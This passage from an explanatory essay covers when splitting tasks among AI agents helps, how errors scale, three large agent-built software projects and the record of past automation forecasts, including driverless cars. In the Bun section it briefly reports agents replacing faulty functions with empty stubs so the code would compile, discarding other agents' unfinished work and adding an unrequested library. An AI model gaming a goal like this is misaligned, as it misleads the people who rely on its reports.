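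Experiments show that whether splitting a task helps depends on the task and on how it is split. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents helped with some tasks but reduced performance by up to 70% on sequential planning. Their formula for predicting when more agents help explained only about 37% of the variation, so a business could not rely on it to choose a design.

Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six frameworks that set up a team of agents automatically. On almost every task, the teams did worse than a simple vote among several attempts by one model, which often cost less than a tenth as much. The exception was a task with several investors' transactions buried in long price tables. An expert split this task by investor, assigned separate agents to extract each investor's figures and do the calculations, and used ordinary code to coordinate them. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 with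 voting to 96.5 with the expert's split, which cost about 16% more. The automatic frameworks gained at most 6.6 points, at roughly two to five times the cost of voting.

The expert's split didn't help every model. The older GPT-4o improved only from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because it couldn't do the individual pieces reliably either. Splitting helps most when a model can do each piece but fails when given the whole task. GPT-5's score of 57.0 would have been poor evidence that it lacked the abilities the task required.

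### When a model can do the parts but not the whole

Researchers call the difference between a model's success on separate subtasks and its success on the combined task the compositionality gap. Albayaydh and colleagues trace the term to Press and colleagues, and report that making models larger doesn't by itself close the gap. The wholesaler's agent might, as separate tasks, find which supplier sent credit note 812 and look up that supplier's payment terms, but still fail when asked for the payment terms of whoever sent credit note 812.

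Some of the gap arises because errors compound. If the agent answers each of the two questions with 90% accuracy and its errors are independent, it should get the combined question right 81% of the time. A lower score would suggest that it has trouble combining the parts. In that case, asking the two questions separately and inserting the first answer into the second question should help.

Splitting a task works less well when the parts constrain each other. Albayaydh and colleagues describe TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model must plan a multi-day trip that meets many requirements at once. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met single requirements far more often. If one agent chose a good hotel and another chose a good flight, the two together could still exceed the budget. Stronger reasoning models later reached about 10%, and about 65% when other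 software checked and criticised the whole plan. GPT-4 is now an old model, but any plan made in pieces still needs a check that the pieces fit together.

### How finely to split a tax decision

A good example for the wholesaler is determining the value-added tax (VAT) on a cross-border invoice. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) splits this job into five decisions: what kind of goods or services the invoice covers, which country's rules apply, what the rate is, whether an exemption applies, and whether the customer must account for the tax instead of the supplier (the "reverse charge"). The last decision depends on the other four.

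Santos tested one, two, three and five workers with the same decisions, tools and model. Ordinary code distributed the work, checked its format and triggered retries. He also tested a single agent without this code. He ran each arrangement five times on each of 40 computer-generated cases, for 200 runs per arrangement. The middle columns show where each incorrect run made its first error.

| Arrangement | Correct | Country | Rate | Reverse charge | Correct after a false record |
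|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.5% | 30 | 0 | 19 | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 23 | 0 | 33 | 40.5% |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 0 | 15 | 19 | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 7 | 10 | 17 | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 6 | 1 | 39 | 31.0% |

Both arrangements with one agent often chose the wrong country. With five workers, most errors came when the last worker had to combine the others' records. Arrangements with two or three workers had the fewest errors in total. This fits the idea that a split can be too fine, but the sample is too small to establish it. Two workers beat five by 6 points, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 12.5. Santos estimates that confirming effects of the size he saw would take about 90 cases.

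The split systems also used more tokens, so they may have done better simply because they had longer instructions. When Santos gave the single agent longer instructions and worked examples, it used 11% more tokens but reached only 76.5%, 6.5 points below the two-worker system, though the interval for that difference again includes zero.

For the last column, Santos replaced one decision with a false one in the correct format. The false decision passed the format checks, and later workers treated it as fact. The coordinating code had it replaced in about 78% of cases, but often too late or with another wrong one. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with a single agent and by 46 to 48.5 points with several workers. This comparison is unfair because the single agent had already written the rest of its answer when Santos inserted the false decision.

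Splitting a task creates places to check the work, but the checks have to cover the content. If the first worker assigns an invoice to the wrong country, a test for missing fields won't detect the error, but a comparison with the supplier's registered address might.

The best result in the experiment came without splitting the task. Santos made the one-worker system lose its first attempt and start again, expecting it only to recover. Its accuracy rose from 72% to 88%, while its token use nearly tripled. He suggests that the restart led to several complete attempts and the checks filtered out some of the bad ones. The finding was unplanned and the study was small, but a business should probably try retries with checks before redesigning a job for several agents.

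### Who finds the split?

In the successful examples, people did much of the difficult work before the agents started. Meyerson and colleagues told MAKER what a step was and how to choose each move. An expert designed the split that helped GPT-5, and Santos defined the five tax decisions himself. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which produces a plan, from execution, which carries it out, and their million-move result is only about execution.

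They also tried to automate the planning. In a small experiment, GPT-4.1 mini agents proposed ways to divide a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, and other agents voted on the proposals. The system repeated this up to a fixed depth, solved the smallest pieces and combined the results, with votes at each stage. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But multiplication is an easy case, because people have known good ways to split it for centuries. For a larger job, two different plans may both be good, so agents can't simply count identical answers. They may also all prefer the same bad plan.

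Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no useful split, or have one that would take too much computation to find. Large software projects are a harder test than puzzles, because nobody can list all the steps at the start.

If a person decides how to split a task, the result depends partly on that person's work. How much this matters in practice depends on how often the task comes up. Suppose a wholesaler pays an expert €2,400 to work out how agents should divide the processing of an invoice. At 12,000 invoices a year, that adds 20 cents to the cost of processing each invoice in the first year and nothing afterwards. For a one-off dispute with a supplier, the wholesaler could probably pay a clerk less than the expert's fee to settle the whole matter.

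## What changes when a task is done at full scale?

A job can grow without becoming longer. If the wholesaler takes on more suppliers, its agent handles more invoices, each one separately. More invoices bring more errors, and the wholesaler has to judge how much harm they do. If it instead replaces all its accounting software, the parts for orders, payments and tax have to work together, and the wholesaler has to check whether they do.

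### A million documents at 99% accuracy

A system that classifies a million documents with 99% accuracy makes 10,000 errors. Whether those errors matter depends on how people use the results.

A historian who wants to know what share of a million old letters mention money can tolerate 10,000 errors if they mostly cancel out. If the true share is half and the system errs equally often in each direction, the estimate will usually be within 0.02 percentage points of the truth. But if the system keeps making the same mistake, such as missing an old word for a coin, and all 10,000 errors go in that direction, the estimate will be one percentage point too low, and adding a million more letters wouldn't correct it.

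A small sample that people have checked can correct it:

- corrected average = average of the system's answers on all documents + average of (right answer − system's answer) on the checked sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to estimate the share of galaxies with spiral arms. They had a model classify a large set of telescope images and used human labels for a smaller set to correct the model's average. If the historian checked 1,000 letters, the typical error would be about 0.3 points. Without the system, the historian would have to read about 25,000 letters to be as precise.

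Errors at the same accuracy can do great harm when each document decides what happens to somebody. Suppose a million people apply for a benefit, 1% of them aren't entitled to it, and the system gets 99% of each group right. It correctly refuses 9,900 of the 10,000 who aren't entitled, but it also refuses 9,900 of the 990,000 who are, so half of its refusals are wrong. It refuses almost 2% of applicants when it should refuse 1%, even if its errors are independent. Errors cancel out only when similar numbers go in each direction, and here the system has 99 times as many chances to refuse wrongly as to approve wrongly.

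From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud, often without human involvement. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong. MiDAS was not a language model, and its error rate is not evidence about current AI. But the case shows why a correct average is not enough when each claimant needs a correct decision.

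In the invented example, the agency could have a person check every refusal, which is 19,800 cases, or about 2% of the total. If the checkers made no mistakes, they would catch all 9,900 wrongful refusals and miss only the 100 people who got a benefit they weren't entitled to.

A full-scale run also reveals failures too rare to show up in a test. A fault that affects one document in 100,000 should appear about ten times in a million documents.

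### Three programs built by many agents

Large software projects show what happens when the parts have to fit together. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) is an interview with the engineer who had agents build a web browser at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools.

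| | Bun port | C compiler | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code produced | about 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | over 1 million lines |
| Agents at once, at most | about 64 | 16 | about 2,000 |
| Duration | 11 days | two weeks | about three weeks |
| Cost of the models | about $165,000 | just under $20,000 | not stated |
| Result | released to users | builds Linux, but can't replace an ordinary compiler | shows some web pages |

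Sumner and Carlini both work for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the models they used, so they had a reason to present the results favourably. Both also report many failures.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Before the translation, Sumner spent about three hours working out rules with the model for turning Zig patterns into Rust. Agents also drew up a table showing how long each piece of data should stay in memory. The rules and table let agents working on separate files make compatible choices. After a trial on three files, one agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another made corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning. Sumner ran about 50 such workflows. Later ones divided about 16,000 compiler errors by component, and then the failing tests by file.

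The agents still got in each other's way. About two minutes into the full translation, they began running commands that set aside or discarded unfinished work in their shared folder, a problem a single agent would never have had. Sumner had to forbid those commands.

Carlini used no planner. Each agent picked an obvious next task and claimed it by writing a small text file. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, but stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which is one giant task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

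Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. GCC compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to be in the new compiler's share, so each agent could look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed another method to find them.

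At Cursor, planning agents divided the browser into tasks that overlapped as little as possible, and worker agents carried them out. Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Wilson Lin, the engineer, let agents submit code with small errors, because requiring every change to compile would have kept other agents waiting. He said other agents soon fixed these errors and they didn't accumulate.

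More agents don't necessarily produce a better program. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a browser that one person built in three days with a single agent. Like Cursor's browser, it displays web pages, but it has 20,000 lines of code rather than about 1.6 million. The two projects had different aims, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

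### Did existing tests explain the success?

Bun already had an unusually good verifier. Its test suite is written in TypeScript, so it works whatever language Bun itself is written in. On one operating system, the suite has 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. The agents also had the original program, which showed what each file should do.

Carlini's agents could use existing compiler tests and compare their results with GCC's. Lin's agents could use the official web standards and the Rust compiler's error messages, and compare their pages with reference pictures. A page that matches its reference picture may still not respond to clicks.

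The project with the best verifier had the best result, but the projects also differed in other ways. They used different models, and Lin never meant to produce a usable browser. Translating a finished program also requires far fewer design decisions than writing a new one.

The compiler project is better evidence because the model stayed the same. Its agents were stuck on compiling Linux until Carlini gave them a way to test parts of it separately. But Carlini had also given the same project to earlier models, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, while Opus 4.6 produced one that could. The success therefore probably required both a capable model and a good verifier.

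Building a good verifier also takes a lot of human work. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. The $165,000 for Bun leaves out Sumner's own time and the years his team spent writing tests. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the translation, though nobody tested this.

People also had to notice when agents met the wrong goal. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced some faulty functions with empty ones. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and he confirmed that the tests were running before he accepted the new version. Lin hadn't told his agents which parts to write themselves and couldn't correct them during a run, and they added an outside page-layout library that he didn't want.

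Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the C compiler's code. He was generally impressed and argued that design matters more when AI automates the writing of code, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026).

### Defects that appeared later

All of Bun's tests passed before Sumner accepted the translation, but by July he knew of 19 things it had broken, all of which his team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Bun's Zig code had lines that check whether something is true, and these ran in every version of the program. The similar-looking Rust check is left out of the version that users get. One of these checks also added a file to a list, so the released version skipped that step and some web pages no longer updated properly during development.

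Another fault appeared only in large projects. An agent had left a temporary value in the code that stores file names, which lowered the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that.

More faults emerged after the official release in August. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), the release notes for the next version, describes at least 15 of the bugs it fixes as regressions from version 1.4.0. Some may have come from the many features added in 1.4.0, listed in *Bun 1.4* (2026), rather than from the translation.

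These numbers should be compared with the old version's, which also had bugs. Sumner counts 128 bugs that the Rust version fixed. Prisma, a software company that used the new version early, found that it worked better for the company's purposes than the previous stable release. Prisma also warned that people still needed to audit the code marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler can't rule out memory errors. In July, about 4% of the code was marked this way.

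The other two programs had more serious limits. The C compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but the code it produced ran more slowly than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. New features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the faults but did not fully succeed.

Cursor's browser couldn't run JavaScript, which many websites need, because an agent had switched it off while other agents worked on it. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) objected that Cursor's announcement gave no working version, build instructions or demonstration that others could reproduce. A week later, Lin showed Willison the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN, though slowly. This showed that the browser could load pages, but not that outsiders could have checked the original claim.

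### How one slow or weak step limits the rest

Even if agents write code much faster, users may not get new software much sooner. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when a share f of the work becomes s times as fast:

- overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a new version of a program takes eight weeks to code and two weeks to review and approve. If agents write the code ten times as fast, the total falls from ten weeks to 2.8, which makes the whole job only about 3.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only five times as fast. If the tenfold speed-up also produced so much code that review and approval took four weeks, the whole job would be only about 2.1 times as fast.

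Amdahl's law is about time, but a single step can also limit quality. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer modelled products that lose much of their value if one task goes badly. He named the model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each task has a quality q between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's value that survives that task:

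- expected value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Ten tasks with a quality of 0.99 each preserve about 90% of the value. If one of them drops to 0.5, only 46% remains, and perfecting the other nine would raise this to just 50%. The qualities multiply in the same way as errors compound over a long task, but here the tasks don't have to follow one another.

The C compiler nearly failed in this way. Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start on ordinary PC chips, and the agents couldn't make their version small enough. That alone would have made the rest useless on those machines, but Carlini's project used GCC for that piece. The model can therefore be too pessimistic when a business can buy or borrow the weak part.

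*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's model to AI. A worker has limited time, so automating one task leaves more time for the others. Suppose a worker spends half the day on each of two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. The product keeps 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of its value. If a machine does one task with a quality of 0.4, the worker can spend all day on the other and do it perfectly. The product keeps 0.4 × 1, or 40%, of its value, although the machine is worse at its task than the worker was. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other like this, adding up the tasks AI can do overstates how many workers it will replace.

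### More code, but fewer extra releases

Studies of developers also find that output grows less at later stages. He et al. (July 2026) studied 802 developers and measured pull requests (proposed changes to a program) at 2.09 times the baseline. But maintainers reject many patches that pass automatic tests, so doubling the number of proposals doesn't necessarily double the number of useful changes.

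Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, to 2.8 times its earlier level, but raised software releases by only 30%. If Amdahl's law explained the whole difference, coding would have made up about 36% of the work behind a release. This estimate is rough because neither measure captures the value of the work. Developers who use agents may split the same work into more changes, which would exaggerate the growth in coding. Teams may also put more improvements into each release, which would make the 30% too low.

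One reply is that businesses need time to reorganise. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how factories first replaced their steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else the same. The large gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and factories could arrange the machines to suit the flow of work.

The agent projects show early signs of such changes. Nobody could read a million new lines of Rust in 11 days, so Sumner relied on tests and on agents that reviewed the code, and read only part of it himself. Lin accepted temporary errors so agents didn't have to wait for each other. The 30% rise in releases may therefore reflect how teams work today more than what AI will eventually allow.

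However, the reply gives no date, and some steps are hard to shorten. A team can automate its tests in a few weeks, but it can't easily speed up a regulator's approval or make customers learn a new program every month. The bottleneck may also result from someone's choice. If the wholesaler's agent prepares payments within minutes but the owner approves them only on Fridays, suppliers don't get their money any sooner. The owner could approve small payments to known accounts automatically and review the large ones on Fridays.

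## How have past forecasts of automation turned out?

For more than 70 years, people have forecast that computers would soon take over some kind of human work. Some forecasts failed because no machine could do the work, some because machines did it too unreliably, and some because employers were slow to use machines that did it well. Others came true years earlier than predicted. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what each forecaster claimed and what machines could do at the time.

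### Machine translation

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University had a computer translate more than 60 Russian sentences into English in front of reporters and officials. The Georgetown linguist Léon Dostert forecast that in "five, perhaps three years" machines might well translate in important areas of several languages. *Electronic Translation* (1954), a report in an engineering journal, also records his caveat that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. He thought translating scientific literature might need as many as 100 rules, compared with the six used in the demonstration.

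*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains how the translation program worked. Its dictionary held 250 Russian word stems and endings, each with one or two English equivalents and number codes. The rules used the codes to choose between the equivalents and decide whether to swap neighbouring words. For example, the stem "ugl-" can mean "coal" or "angle", and the program chose "angle" when the ending was "-a".

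Most of the sentences were close variations on a few patterns from chemistry, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes" and "Starch is produced out of potatoes". The team had prepared the rules and dictionary to cover them. The demonstration therefore showed that a computer could translate sentences it had been prepared for, which is much easier than translating a new text.

In 1964, US government agencies set up a committee, ALPAC, to review machine translation. Its chairman, John Pierce, defined it as producing useful text without any human translation or editing. By that definition, Pierce (1965) wrote, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and "none is in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected text cost more than ordinary human translations.

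ALPAC (1966) recommended research on language and better machine aids for human translators. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions were still working on machine translation. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the 1966 report ended substantial US funding for about 20 years and convinced the public that machine translation was hopeless.

ALPAC was right about the near future, but the public drew a much stronger conclusion from its report. The US Air Force and others were already using imperfect machine translation, and from 1977 a Canadian system translated weather forecasts, which use a small vocabulary and repeat the same phrases. Google Translate launched in 2006 with a method that learned from human translations instead of relying on handwritten rules. Ten years later, Google said the service had 500 million users and translated more than 100 billion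 words a day.

Dostert's forecast was therefore about 50 years early for everyday text. Many readers now use translations that nobody has edited, because a clumsy sentence in a hotel review does little harm. Contracts and medical instructions usually still need a human translator or reviser. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) estimate that about 28,000 more translation jobs would have appeared in the United States since 2010 without machine translation.

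### Simon's forecasts of 1958 and 1965

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four forecasts for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion unless the rules barred it, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, computers would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

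They had some reason to be confident. Their program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. But people had already proved those theorems, and chess programs still played badly. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost 30 years after the deadline. A program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996.

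In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon forecast that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man could do. He did not expect them to take every job, because he thought people would keep the work at which they had a comparative advantage. In 1985 machines were still far from that level of capability, and none could hold an ordinary conversation or tidy a room. They lacked these abilities, so retries and better checks would not have helped.

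### Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. By then, neural networks had become very good at classifying photographs, and Google researchers were about to publish a system that detected diabetic eye disease about as well as eye doctors.

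Hinton's outer limit of ten years has passed, and hospitals still want more radiologists. Mousa (2025) reports in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, found that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, although it used more than 250 AI models. Hinton told Lohr that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

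AI tools read some medical images well enough to change radiologists' work. In MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings, though a radiologist still looked at every scan. Other tools have been less reliable. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, and in three of five comparisons the networks did significantly worse at hospitals that had not supplied the training images.

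Reading images is also only part of the job. Mousa cites a study in which it took 36% of radiologists' time and much of the rest went to patients, colleagues and teaching. By Amdahl's law, even instant and perfect image reading would let a radiologist handle only about 1.6 times as many cases. Hospitals order more scans when scans become faster and cheaper. Hinton was partly right about AI's ability to read images, but his advice to stop training radiologists would have left hospitals badly short of staff.

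### What the 47% figure meant

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) is the source of the claim that 47% of American jobs are at risk from computers. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. A statistical model based on those labels then estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable, using nine characteristics such as the need for originality, persuasion or finger dexterity. Occupations with a probability above 70% counted as high risk, and these employed 47% of American workers. The estimate for bookkeeping clerks was 98%.

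Frey and Osborne wrote that machines could potentially do these jobs in "perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not estimating how many jobs machines would actually take, which also depends on wages, regulation and public resistance. The United States had over 20 million more jobs in 2025 than in 2013, but this does not refute Frey and Osborne, because they did not forecast mass unemployment.

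Their estimate extends experts' opinions from 70 occupations to several hundred more, so it can't be more accurate than those opinions. It also treats everyone in an occupation alike. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks individual workers reported and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk, because many people in "automatable" occupations also do things that are hard to automate. The wholesaler's clerk, for instance, also has to phone suppliers about disputed bills.

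### Driverless cars from 1995 to 2020

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles. They steered the other 51 miles or so and worked the accelerator and brakes throughout. The route was mostly motorway. That year, Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich also took a Mercedes to Denmark and back. The car controlled its own speed as well as its steering, and it drove itself for about 95% of the way.

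DARPA, the American defence research agency, then held three races for driverless vehicles. In 2004, none of the 15 vehicles got further than about seven miles along a 142-mile desert course. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007, six completed a course through the streets of a closed air base, among other cars but without pedestrians. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

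After such rapid progress, companies made confident promises:

| Company | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | In 2016, a car without a steering wheel in taxi service by 2021 | Its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| General Motors | In 2017, a driverless service in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise carried the public from 2022, and GM stopped funding it in 2024 |
| Waymo | In 2018, up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | It opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 |
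| Tesla | In 2019, more than a million robotaxis by the following year | It had none in October 2024 |

The Tesla entry comes from Stratechery's *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons*, an essay on the company's plans. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had already said in 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away.

Self-driving cars could drive well for long stretches by about 2014, as Karpathy's ride showed. They still needed someone ready to take over, because cars that drive enough miles meet rare situations every day. Their mistakes can also do far more harm than a wrong invoice. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars in California after one dragged an injured woman along a street in 2023.

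### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo now has roughly 4,000 cars. It plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report described by Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The 2027 target matches the number of Jaguars it announced in 2018. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg's estimates for the 13 metropolitan regions with commercial service: San Francisco has more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, while Denver and San Antonio have only dozens.

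Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data analysed by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is 50% more than a year earlier, but only about a twentieth of the million daily trips that Waymo once had in mind for all its cities.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

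| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes, and they include crashes that were another driver's fault. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes compared with 169 expected. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

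Waymo's own staff made the comparison, as they did in an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. But the crash reports are public, so outsiders can check the counts. The human figures are harder to establish because people fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury figure to account for them. Without that adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall to about 700, and Waymo would still have about 74% fewer.

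The human figures also leave out motorways, and they average over all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Waymo's lead over careful, sober drivers would therefore be smaller than these figures suggest. The distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test would need if nobody died, but Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries. The table is strong evidence of fewer injuries on city streets, but it doesn't establish a lower death rate.

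### Help from people, and places the cars can't go

Waymo's cars send a request for help when they can't determine what to do. Stratechery wrote in 2024 that a remote driver could take over the car. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the US Senate in February 2026 that staff in the United States and the Philippines guide the cars but never drive them. Staff might, for example, explain an unusual obstacle.

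Hubbard reports that the cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times between July and September, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 206 miles. Almost half the miles were driven empty, so if the stops were spread evenly, only about two in 100 rides were interrupted with a passenger on board. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, which suggests that a larger fleet will need more helpers unless the software improves.

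Some conditions still stop the service altogether. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months before starting to return in late July. It also paused service in San Antonio for five months after cars got stuck on flooded roads, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. In San Francisco, traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power outage drew public criticism, according to DiFeliciantonio's (2026) *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*.

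Crash statistics don't capture such failures, because a stationary car can block an ambulance without injuring anyone. A power outage can also cause errors in many cars at once, so their errors are correlated in a way that human drivers' errors are not. Separately, federal agencies are investigating cases in which Waymo cars drove past school buses while children were getting on or off.

### Tesla in late 2026

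Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and began running cars without monitors in January 2026. The service was small at first. Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) reported about 50 Tesla robotaxis in the city in June, compared with more than 250 from Waymo, and waits that sometimes exceeded 30 minutes.

Tesla's mileage without a monitor has grown quickly since then. In July, Tesla reported 380,000 miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 18 October the total was 3.1 million, according to Tesla's own data (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Robotaxi Tesla*), which is still only about 1% of Waymo's distance. In November, Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles on the Texas register and Waymo had 1,321, but a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders (Teslarati,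 2026, *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*).

Tesla reports no injuries in those 3.1 million miles and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below about one per million miles, or a third of Tesla's estimate for human drivers. But that estimate may not apply to the roads Tesla's cars use. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) describes small zones with mostly low-speed routes that avoid highways and difficult parts of the city. The distance is also far too short to estimate the rate of serious injuries, since at Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have caused fewer than one serious crash over it.

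Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, opened to the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). In the San Francisco area, Tesla's service still has a person at the wheel. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article partly written with AI, counts 43 crash reports for the robotaxi service, with a median speed of 1 mph just before the crash.

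In 2019, Elon Musk forecast about a million self-driving Teslas. Seven years later, the Texas register lists about 1,500. Tesla now says that customers' own cars may drive without supervision from the second quarter of 2027, but only within its robotaxi zones.

### Two readings of the driverless car record

How long driverless cars took to go from demonstration to product depends heavily on which demonstration one counts. A computer steered a minivan across America in 1995, 25 years before Waymo first offered the public rides without a driver. Counting from 1995 suggests that an ability can exist for decades before it becomes dependable. But the minivan had shown only that it could stay in a lane. It couldn't brake, stop at a traffic light or avoid a pedestrian. Vehicles first drove themselves through streets with traffic in the 2007 race, 13 years before Waymo's public service, and Karpathy's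 ride came only about six years before it.

On the other reading, the forecasts were late but came true in some cities. Someone who forecast in 2015 that people would be able to hail a driverless taxi by 2020 was right about part of the Phoenix area, and a resident of San Francisco today can reasonably say that driverless taxis have arrived. But the companies' promises should still count as wrong on this reading, because most of them included a scale and a date. Waymo promised 20,000 cars and Tesla promised a million, and neither company came close by its deadline.

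Reliability was the main obstacle before 2020, but costs and permits have since contributed to the delay. California didn't approve Waymo's expansion to 18 counties until August 2026, and 47.9% of its miles there carry no passenger, which raises the cost of each paid ride. Reliability still matters, as the flooded roads show, so regulators and customers don't fully explain the slow growth since 2020.

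### Forecasts that were too slow

Some experts made the opposite mistake about the same technology. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. Six years later, Google announced that its self-driving cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with people supervising them. Levy and Murnane had assumed that a programmer would have to write the driver's rules, but the cars could learn much of what they needed from data.

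A forecast about the board game Go was further off. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016.

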